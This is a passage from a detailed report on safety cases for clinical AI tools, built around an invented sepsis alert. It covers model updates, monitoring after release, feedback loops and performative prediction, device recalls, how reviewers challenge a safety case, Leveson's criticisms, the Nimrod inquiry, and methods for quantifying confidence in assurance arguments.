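A plan works best for an adaptive model, which has separate versions to test. Suppose the invented sepsis alert instead learned from every admission. A test with a 5-point margin needs 250 sepsis cases, which take 6,250 admissions to collect, so the model would have changed 6,250 times by the end of the test. The developer could let a copy learn in the background, freeze it from time to time, and release the frozen copy if it passes. This would solve the testing problem by making the tool an adaptive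 model, but the tool would lose the fast response that made continual learning attractive.

Another approach is to automate the test. In *Robust by Design*, Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates a model that recognises a type of kidney damage in tissue images from patients with lupus. The system selects new images that resemble the training data and that the model classifies with confidence, labels them with the model's own predictions, and retrains the model. It accepts the new model if no performance measure falls by more than 5% of its previous value.

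Daouk and colleagues tested this with five images, adding each one separately to the original training data. Sensitivity fell by 2.5% to 4.4% in every case, and all five updates passed. These percentages match a fall from 161 correctly identified images out of 257 to between 154 and 157. They call the changes negligible because the AUC and overall accuracy hardly moved, but only a fifth of the images show this damage, so accuracy can stay almost the same when sensitivity falls. One new image among about 8,000 probably didn't cause the fall, but the retraining itself may have, especially if the original model happened to perform unusually well. Five successive losses of 4.4%, each measured against the previous version, would reduce sensitivity from 63% to 50%, and every update would still pass the test.

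The system learns only from familiar images that the model is already confident about, so it learns least about new kinds of patient. If the model is confident but wrong, the system also adds that mistake to the training data.

An approval policy can partly adapt to changes in the patient population. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, notes that the earlier error guarantees hold only if the data stay similar over time. Her newer method runs many approval strategies at once, some of which approve updates more readily than others, and gives more weight to those that have performed well. It can also decline to make a prediction. If patients change only gradually, the method keeps the average loss below the sum of the penalty for declining and a chosen margin.

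This guarantee limits only the average error, so it still allows periods of poor performance. Suppose the hospital treats declining to predict as equivalent to a 10% chance of error and sets a margin of 2 points. Eleven months with 10% errors and one month with 30% would still average under the 12% limit. The hospital must also judge how harmful declining is, since a sepsis alert that declines to predict leaves the nurse without a warning. The model in use may also be a weighted blend of several versions, and nobody has tested that blend as a whole.

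Feng's method also requires that someone can find the right answer for every monitored patient. The alert itself can make this impossible, because a patient who gets antibiotics after an early alert may never meet the definition of sepsis. The record then shows a false alarm, and a model trained on such records could learn not to raise alerts for the patients they help. Randomly withholding some alerts would show what happens without them, but it would deny some patients a warning. More frequent retraining doesn't help, because the new labels contain the same error.

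If each of the 95 organisations using Epic's revised sepsis model retrains it on its own records, each version needs its own test, because a result from one is little evidence about the others. The small hospital in the table above would need 15 months for even the lenient 5-point test, and its patients could be quite different by the end. Hospitals could pool their cases to test the retraining procedure, but the average result could hide a bad model at one hospital.

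In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI, which can change when another company updates the underlying model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that changes to the prompts, the safeguards or the way the device retrieves information can also alter it. A manufacturer can plan its own changes, but it can't describe in advance an update that another company hasn't announced. It could require a fixed version of the underlying model in its contract and test any replacement before switching.

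The FDA is accepting comments on the discussion paper, which is not a policy, until 19 October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One question in the paper is whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. For the sepsis alert, that would be reasonable only if the hospital could notice a fall in sensitivity within weeks. At 2,000 cases a year, a fall from 86% to 78% would mean about three more missed patients a week, and staff may not realise that the alert missed them.

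## Monitoring a released tool and keeping its argument true

A safety case can become false after release even if nobody changes the tool. The argument for the invented sepsis alert assumed that blood results enter a patient's record within two hours, and it failed when the hospital closed its laboratory. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that can undermine a well-supported claim, including new software, poorly calibrated sensors and different human behaviour. Developers and users therefore have to keep checking whether the claims and assumptions hold. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance says manufacturers should have a plan for this, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

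### Turning assumptions into measurements

For each claim or assumption in the safety case, the developer can ask what would show that it had stopped being true. The table does this for the invented sepsis alert, assuming that it only just meets its requirements, with 8,000 alerts and 400 missed cases a year.

| What to watch | Measure | Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Share of blood results that arrive within two hours | Below 95% for a day | Restrict: switch the alert off on wards with late results |
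| Outputs | Alerts per week (154 expected) | More than 190 | Investigate what has changed |
| User behaviour | Share of alerts after which a nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes | Below 85% for a month | Investigate why nurses are slow or dismiss alerts |
| Outcomes | Sepsis cases the alert missed per month (33 expected) | More than 46 | Roll back to the previous version if an update is to blame; otherwise withdraw the alert until someone finds the cause |

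Each trigger is a compromise between false alarms and delay. If missed cases vary only by chance, they will exceed 46 in a month, and set off a false alarm, about once every six years. If the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the average rises to 50 missed cases a month, and each month has about a two-in-three chance of setting off the trigger.

The response to a problem has to fit its cause. Rolling back to the old version won't help if the laboratory has become slower, because that version needs the same blood results. Withdrawing the alert would leave about 31 sepsis patients a week without their warning. The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the alert off at night, because monitoring achieves little if the people on duty lack the authority to act.

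### Early warnings and late outcomes

It can take weeks to establish which patients had sepsis. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, therefore also recommends watching for drift, meaning gradual or sudden shifts in the inputs, the predicted risks and the model's confidence. It recommends checking these separately for different groups of patients, because a change in one group may not show in the overall figures.

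Drift alarms can detect a problem very quickly. In the earlier example of a new virus that doubled the false alarms, the alert would go off about 277 times a week, well above the drift alarm's trigger of 190. Counting missed cases would never reveal this problem, because the alert would still miss 400 a year.

But a drift alarm may not signal any harm. If the hospital opens a maternity ward, the average age and pulse of its patients will change immediately, even if the alert works just as well for the new patients. A monitor that tests 30 inputs every day at the 1% significance level will also raise about 110 false alarms a year by chance. A drift alarm should therefore usually prompt an investigation rather than the tool's withdrawal.

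Harm can also occur without drift in the inputs. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a change in patients' characteristics from a change in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. If a resistant bacterium made the same mild fever more dangerous, the readings could look the same as before while the alert missed more cases.

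Some developers use the model's own uncertainty to warn that a prediction may be wrong. In the kidney-image system built by Daouk and colleagues, a measure of uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUC of about 0.84. The best threshold for the warning was 0.247, but it fell to as little as 0.024 after the researchers retrained the model with one extra image. The developer would therefore have to reset the threshold for each version, and the warning would still miss errors that the model makes confidently.

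Reviewers can also check a random sample of the tool's decisions. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read some of the X-rays that software has reported as normal without human review. If they found no missed abnormalities in 3,000 of these X-rays, the rule of three would imply that the software misses an abnormality in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Sampling is less efficient for the sepsis alert because only about 1% of the 42,000 patients without an alert develop sepsis. Reviewers would find about five cases in 500 records.

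### How a successful alert spoils its own records

Outcome measures also have a problem, because a useful tool changes the outcomes. Suppose 2,000 patients at the example hospital would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alert flags 1,600 of them, and treatment prevents sepsis in half of those.

| | If early treatment had no effect | If early treatment prevents half of the flagged cases |
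| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 1,600 | 800 |
| Missed patients who develop sepsis | 400 | 400 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Alerts | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Measured hit rate | 20% | 10% |

Both columns describe the same model. A manager who saw only the two percentages on the right might withdraw an alert that prevents 800 cases a year.

The number of missed cases is a better guide here because the alert did not affect those patients' treatment. If the model really had got worse and caught only 67% of 2,000 cases, it would have missed about 670 patients instead of 400. This comparison works only if the underlying number of sepsis cases is stable and staff look for sepsis just as carefully in patients without an alert.

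Retraining on these records can make the alert worse. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a pattern of readings that carries a 16% risk of sepsis without early treatment, and the alert goes off when the predicted risk is above 10%. Early treatment halves the risk, so the records show sepsis in only 8% of these patients. A model retrained on the records predicts 8% and raises no alert. The next year, 160 of these patients develop sepsis instead of 80. If the developer then retrains on the newest records, the alert returns, and the following retraining removes it again. If treatment prevented every case, the pattern would look harmless in the records.

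### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant who seems likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using that model. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the cases produced under the previous model:

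θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the cases its use produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is measured on the cases its own use produces.

A stable model doesn't always have the lowest prediction error. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.7 + 0.1 × (p − 0.5), where p is the predicted chance. The stable prediction is 72.2%, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. But a prediction of 75% has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The higher prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds. Prediction error can therefore be a poor goal for a hospital that wants less sepsis, because a tool could lower the error by making sepsis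 easier to predict without making it less common.

The main result gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. The loss must be smooth, with a limit β on how quickly its slope changes, and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount γ. The cases must also respond weakly to the model. If ε is the largest shift in the distribution for each unit of change in the parameters, retraining converges when

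ε < γ/β.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance to less than 0.1% of its original size. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart.

If any of the conditions for convergence fails, retraining may never settle. The retrained sepsis alert keeps alternating because a small change in predicted risk, from just above 10% to just below it, completely changes the patient's treatment. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar toy example in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

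The theory assumes that using the same model twice always produces the same distribution of data, so it doesn't cover changes that the model didn't cause, such as a new virus. The credit-scoring simulation uses real applicants' data but assumes a formula for how they change their details to get a loan, so it can't show how strong the effect is at a real bank.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. A survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a version in which people lose trust after inaccurate predictions and respond differently to later ones, as nurses might. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), when predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. The paper proves that some methods of continual learning can still achieve stability in a broader sense, whatever the response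 to the predictions, but the stable result could still be bad for a hospital's patients.

### Harmful models that look accurate

A model can also harm people while its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prediction. Fast-growing tumours are more deadly, so patients who have them no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to it, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit.

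Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 of whom survive six months with or without treatment, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, 50 of whom survive with treatment but only 30 without it. When the hospital treated everyone, the model's AUC was 0.60. After the hospital starts using the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die and the AUC rises to 0.70. The model looks more accurate because the patients it marked as likely to die now die more often.

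The researchers prove that a change in AUC can mean either harm or benefit, depending on which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats now.

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
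| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The sepsis alert is closest to the first row. If we treat the alert as a score with two values, its AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.76 in the example above because it prevents so many cases.

Their other main result is that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the hospital either didn't change anyone's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. Good calibration after release, which usually looks reassuring, can therefore mean that the tool achieved nothing.

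These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment, no change in the mix of patients, and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. Before they had alerts, real hospitals already treated some sepsis patients early, so the table isn't a suitable test of a real tool. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that benefit to patients might help explain poor results such as those of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan, but they give no evidence that it did.

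### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to keep a held-out group of patients for whom staff don't see the alerts. If the invented hospital randomly chose 5% of its admissions for this group, about 100 of these patients would develop sepsis each year, which is enough to estimate the alert's sensitivity to within about eight percentage points. But the alert would have flagged 80 of them, and treatment would have prevented 40 of the cases. Narrowing the margin to five points would raise the number of avoidable cases to almost 100 a year. Withholding alerts is much harder to justify now than in a silent trial before release, because the hospital has reason to believe that the alert works.

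Randomising the threshold limits the experiment to patients with borderline scores. If the alert normally goes off at a score of 60, the hospital could decide at random whether to show it for scores between 55 and 65. Some patients just above 60 would lose a warning, but others just below would gain one, so the total number of cases prevented may hardly change. Suppose 10% of these patients develop sepsis without an alert and 5% with one. The hospital would need about 430 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply only to patients near the threshold and would be little help in estimating the alert's overall sensitivity.

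With causal adjustment, analysts estimate what would have happened without treatment and correct the records, so no warnings have to be withheld. If treatment prevents half of the flagged cases, the 800 recorded cases correspond to 1,600 without treatment, and the corrected sensitivity is 80%. If it prevents only a third, they correspond to 1,200, and the sensitivity is 75%. It is hard to know which is true. Analysts could compare treated and untreated flagged patients, but nurses tend to dismiss alerts for patients who look well, so the groups would differ from the start.

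van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model, and comparing the outcomes of their patients. They also suggest models that predict a patient's risk under a stated treatment. A model that predicts the risk of sepsis without early antibiotics would not treat a successful alert as a false alarm, but developers need causal adjustment or randomised data to train it.

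Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses part of this problem for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The Article doesn't prescribe a method. Its rule on feedback loops also doesn't cover a locked model that harms patients through self-fulfilling predictions, and it isn't obvious whether a model its developer retrains once a year "continues to learn".

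### Updating the safety case during use

Monitoring results are more useful if people can see which part of the safety case they affect. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, links the two with safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and someone has to respond. Each row of the monitoring table above could become an SPI. Late blood results would be a leading indicator, because they give warning before harm occurs, and missed sepsis cases would be a lagging one.

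In an ordinary safety case, an SPI can refute a claim but can't strengthen it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a numerical method that does both. It gives each claim three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty due to a lack of evidence. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

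belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

Their example is a program that detects traffic cones around roadworks. The SPI covers ten video frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half the cones. Suppose the claim starts with 16 observations for it and 2 against, and the next ten frames contain two violations.

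| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim before the update | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The ten new frames alone | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Claim after adding the new evidence | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Claim after the penalty | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Adding the evidence gives 24 observations for the claim and 4 against. Belief in the claim stays at 0.80 despite the violations, because there is now more evidence overall. The method therefore adds a penalty that moves some of this belief to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that a violation occurred. The belief in a violation is 0.17 here, so the penalty moves 17% of 0.80, or about 0.13. With no violations, there would have been no penalty and belief in the claim would have risen to 0.87.

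Herd and colleagues tested the method only in a driving simulator. In the scenarios they report, belief fell after violations and rose without them, and a short night-time drive left some uncertainty. These results show that the calculation behaves as intended, but not that it would help prevent accidents. The simulator also provides the exact position of every cone, while a real car would need another source of correct answers, such as a second sensor or people who label the video later.

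The example's way of counting evidence is a bigger weakness. Before release, the claim rests on the detector finding 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%). In use, the SPI counts frames, so a detector that misses 40% of the cones in every frame never causes a violation, and belief in the claim rises. A frame with no cones in it also counts as a success, so driving on an empty road makes the detector look safer. The method also assumes that windows are independent, although neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. In the example above, just 20 frames without a violation would bring belief back to 0.80.

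For the sepsis alert, a simpler approach may be enough. The hospital could list each claim with its latest measurement, the date and the person responsible, and suspend the claim when a trigger goes off. Three decimal numbers would add little unless staff had agreed what to do when belief falls to 0.67.

### Failures found after release

Recalls give some evidence of what goes wrong in practice. In the US, a recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the same 903 devices as an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical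 Use*. The table also includes *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

| Study | Devices recalled | Timing or cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43% of 182 recalls came within a year of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 43 of 903 (4.8%) | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 40 of 691 (5.8%) | 75% of 113 recalls involved software problems |

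Lee and colleagues report that early recalls were about twice as common among AI-enabled devices as among all devices cleared by the same route. They attribute 109 of the 182 recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement. Other recalls involved ordinary software faults, such as scans that were lost or went to several patients, so the wrong-record hazard on the sepsis alert's list is realistic.

Recalls seem to be more common among devices without published clinical evidence, but the strength of the link is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues found that 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. After they adjusted for other differences, the recall rate for devices with missing information about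 such studies was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes the possibility of no difference. Neither study can show that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had at some point been reported to have problems with how people used them. Ren and colleagues also say that such problems were the most common trigger for recalls, but they did not record whether a reported problem led to the recall.

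A low number of recalls doesn't show that few tools fail, because someone has to notice a failure and report it. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports of adverse events linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023. More than 98% came from fewer than five devices, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The manufacturers of these devices may simply have been more diligent about reporting. None of the reports included the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional.

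The FDA's form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, which don't suit a gradual loss of accuracy. If the invented sepsis alert's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the alert would miss 200 more patients a year. Each miss would look like one of the 400 already expected, so staff might never file a report.

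## Reviewing the case and deciding on release

Before a tool goes into use, someone other than its developer should read the safety case and decide whether to accept it. This reviewer might be a safety committee in a hospital or an outside authority in a regulated industry. By then the developer has usually spent months on the tool and wants to release it, so the reviewer is most useful when looking for ways the argument could be wrong.

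### Reviewing one claim

Suppose the developer of the sepsis alert claims that it is safe for the adult wards because it detected 87% of sepsis cases in validation. The claim looks strong because the required minimum is 80%.

The reviewer should first restate the claim precisely enough for a test to prove it false. "Safe", "detected" and "validation" could each mean several things. The reviewer asks and learns that testers ran version 2 of the alert on 12,500 stored admissions, 500 of which involved sepsis. The alert went off at some point during the stay for 435 of those 500 patients. The hospital plans to install version 3. A claim that fits the decision would be, "On the adult wards, version 3 alerts staff before treatment begins in at least 80% of sepsis cases, and at least 20% of its alerts are right." The submitted claim left out any requirement for the share of alerts that are right.

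The reviewer next looks for the assumptions that matter most to the decision. A quick way to find them is to calculate how far the result could drop before the decision changes. The alert must succeed in 400 of the 500 cases to pass, and it was credited with 435, so it can lose only 35. An assumption that could affect five cases can wait. The assumption that the alerts came before treatment could affect far more, so the reviewer asks for the times. In 60 of the 435 cases, doctors had already started antibiotics. That leaves 375 timely alerts, or 75% (95% interval about 71% to 79%), so Version 2 fails the requirement that the developer said it had passed.

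The reviewer also looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. "The model might be wrong" is too vague to count, because nobody could investigate it. The table lists four defeaters for the sepsis alert.

| Defeater | What it casts doubt on | What could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some alerts came after treatment had begun | The step from "went off" to "useful" | A recount of timely alerts only |
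| The testers used version 2 | The step from the old version to the new one | A test of version 3 on new cases |
| Some recorded diagnoses of sepsis may be wrong | The evidence | Clinicians recheck a sample of records without seeing the alerts |
| At night, one doctor covers six wards | The claim that the alert is safe in use | Response times from a trial that includes nights |

Developers tend to overlook defeaters that lie outside their own work. A night nurse or the laboratory manager may find them faster. The reviewer can ask them to imagine that, a year after release, the alert has harmed a patient, and to explain how it happened.

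The developer then has to refute each defeater, change the tool or the claim, or record a residual doubt that someone with authority accepts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a claim that a company's monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. If nobody can remove or reduce a serious doubt about such a claim, the case has failed. A developer can easily label an unsolved problem a "residual doubt", so the reviewer should ask why the developer thinks the remaining risk is small.

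Next, the reviewer checks whether the evidence matches the planned release in model version, threshold, data-preparation software, hospital, patients, period and how staff see the output. Here the model version differs. Running version 3 on the same 500 cases would be easy, but the developer may have used those cases to improve it, so the reviewer needs new ones to make the decision.

Finally, the reviewer asks what result would have stopped the release. If the developer can't name one, or chose the pass mark after seeing the scores, the test had little chance of counting against the tool. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a measure that makes this exact. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E, it is

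log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Evidence for a claim is strong only if it would be much less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a good alert has a 95% chance of passing a test and a bad one has a 90% chance. A pass then raises a reviewer's confidence that the alert is good from 50% to only 51%. If a bad alert had a 5% chance of passing, the reviewer's confidence would rise to 95%. Passing the developer's test was weak evidence because an alert that goes off only after doctors have acted could still pass.

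### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She began studying them while advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing them as the remedy. She set out her objections in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and summarised them in a 2014 mailing-list discussion.

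Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and reviewers who read their argument are prone to the same bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

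Leveson also doubts that regulators can find enough qualified reviewers, because each applicant may use a different kind of argument. By her figures, Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She adds that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape the detailed procedures they had to follow.

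She prefers rules that prescribe the analysis, because a required process doesn't let the applicant choose what to show. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist in the same discussion, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs don't also suffer badly from confirmation bias. Both have a point. A rule requiring developers of sepsis alerts to report how many alerts were timely would have exposed the flawed claim at once, but a reviewer could still interpret a borderline result generously. Good rules also depend on long experience with similar systems, and developers of learned tools have much less of it than aircraft makers do.

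### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

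The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces Haddon-Cave's judgement that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He therefore blamed the way people had done the work, not the idea of a safety case. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, which he particularly welcomed.

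The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and *The Nimrod Review* gives it a share of the blame. So besides being independent, the hospital's reviewer needs time to examine the data, access to the people who produced them and the power to stop the release. The reviewer should also distrust a developer's argument that an alert must be safe because other hospitals have used it for years. Epic's first sepsis model was in use at hundreds of hospitals before outsiders published their evaluation of it.

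### Whether safety cases improve safety

Leveson points out that few objective studies have compared safety cases with other forms of regulation. She adds that civil aviation, which has one of the best accident records, relies on prescriptive rules, while some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls the claim about these industries bold. Their higher accident rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any rules.

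Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, replied in the same discussion that too many other factors differ between countries and industries for anyone to isolate the effect of regulation. He thought safety cases should be better than prescriptive rules if people made them properly, but he wasn't convinced that any industry, except possibly railways, consistently does so. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50.

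In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021) reject some of the criticisms but accept that the one about confirmation bias is credible. They add that nobody has established the effectiveness of most other safety activities either. That is a fair reason not to single out safety cases for criticism, but it is not a reason to trust them.

Smaller experiments are feasible. Rae suggested testing which errors reviewers catch, whether an explicit argument helps them, and how much they are influenced by being told beforehand that the system is probably safe. A hospital could run a similar test by planting ten errors, such as a result from the wrong version of the system, in a copy of a safety case and counting how many its reviewers find.

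### Independent review and Assurance 2.0

The usual remedy for confirmation bias is to assign someone else to disagree, as in OpenAI's plan for a written dissent before each large training run. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check whether the evidence in a submitted case is authentic and complete. They also propose a shared registry of verified cases, which overseers could use to compare systems and trace later changes. These checks would help with tampering and omissions, but Leveson's question of where enough experts would come from remains unanswered.

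*Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a method of the same name by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Developers build the argument from a few standard kinds of step, search systematically for defeaters (doubts about the argument), and record each defeater and their response in the case. A later reader can then see which doubts the developers considered, whereas an ordinary safety case may contain only the favourable side.

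Reviewers first check the logic by asking whether the sub-claims, if all true, guarantee the claim above them. Any condition that this inference depends on becomes a separate "sideclaim". For the invented alert, the inference from stored records to next year's patients could have the sideclaim that the laboratory will remain equally fast. The reviewers then examine the defeaters. They may estimate their confidence as a number only after completing both steps.

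The aim is an argument so well supported that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This ideal is useful but very hard to meet for a learned model, because nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its outputs. People also have to think of a defeater before they can record it. A long list of answered defeaters may show thorough work or just that the developer chose easy ones, so the reviewer should add some the developer hasn't seen.

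### Putting a number on confidence

Words such as "high confidence" mean different things to different people. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, whose planners interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. Numerical estimates can also mislead. In another of their examples, managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on estimates that understated the risk, while engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

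The simplest way to calculate confidence in the top claim is to multiply the confidence in each sub-claim. With independent sub-claims at 95% each, this gives about 86% for three sub-claims (0.95³) and 36% for 20. If the sub-claims may be related, a more cautious method adds up the doubt in each one, which gives 85% for three and 0% for 20. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations but no longer do so for general use, because the result is always very low and hardly depends on the actual argument.

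Other researchers have proposed more elaborate methods. Some use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show, with probabilities, how uncertain statements depend on one another. Others use separate numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as Herd and colleagues did for the traffic-cone detector. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the answers still made sense. For nine of the 12, they found a case where the answer was implausible. The other three couldn't be tested this way, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third had one that didn't suit the test.

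One example concerned a system with 21 hazards. The table shows the calculated support for the claim that the developers had dealt with all of them.

| Version of the argument | Support for the claim (maximum 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.80 |
| Evidence for one hazard is now strongly unfavourable | 0.77 |
| The same bad evidence, with 19 of the other hazards combined into one | 0.08 |

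The second row is dangerous because 20 good results almost completely hide a bad one. The third row describes the same system and evidence as the second, but the analysts divided the hazards differently, which changes the answer from acceptable to unacceptable.

In another method, confidence that the system was safe started at 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Somebody using this method could therefore have almost no confidence in the list and still be fairly sure that the system was safe.

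They also found little evidence that the methods work. In the only experiment, 31 students judged short arguments, and the method's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they judged the same argument twice. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students to set up the method. In another team's survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the team's method would lead to more accurate assessments, but the experts had only watched a presentation.

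Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 and revised their paper in March 2026. They argue that most of the implausible results arise because other methods calculate confidence in arguments that reviewers should already have rejected. In Assurance 2.0, strongly unfavourable evidence about one hazard would stop the assessment before anyone calculated a number. Their new calculation depends on why an argument has several sub-claims. If two different tests check for the same fault, the second can increase confidence. If the sub-claims cover separate parts of the problem, the method may average the confidence in them. It then multiplies the result by the confidence in any sideclaim. In the example with the hazard list, 90% confidence in the other sub-claims and 85% in the list would give 76.5%. If confidence in the list were only 0.1%, the result would fall to 0.09%.

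One of the original objections still applies to the averaging. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the developer splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each smaller sub-claim would have less evidence and reviewers would lower their confidence in it. Careful reviewers probably would, but the formula doesn't require this, and a developer who wants a higher average has a reason to keep each sub-claim at 95%.

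The reply makes a good case for working through the logic and defeaters first and leaving the numbers until last. But it relies on reasoning and worked examples, and doesn't settle whether the numbers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different reviewers get similar results for the same argument, and whether systems with higher scores later have fewer accidents. Until someone has made these checks, a confidence score is more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding on release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves users to decide how much confidence is enough.

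A number can still help reviewers think about the consequences of being wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

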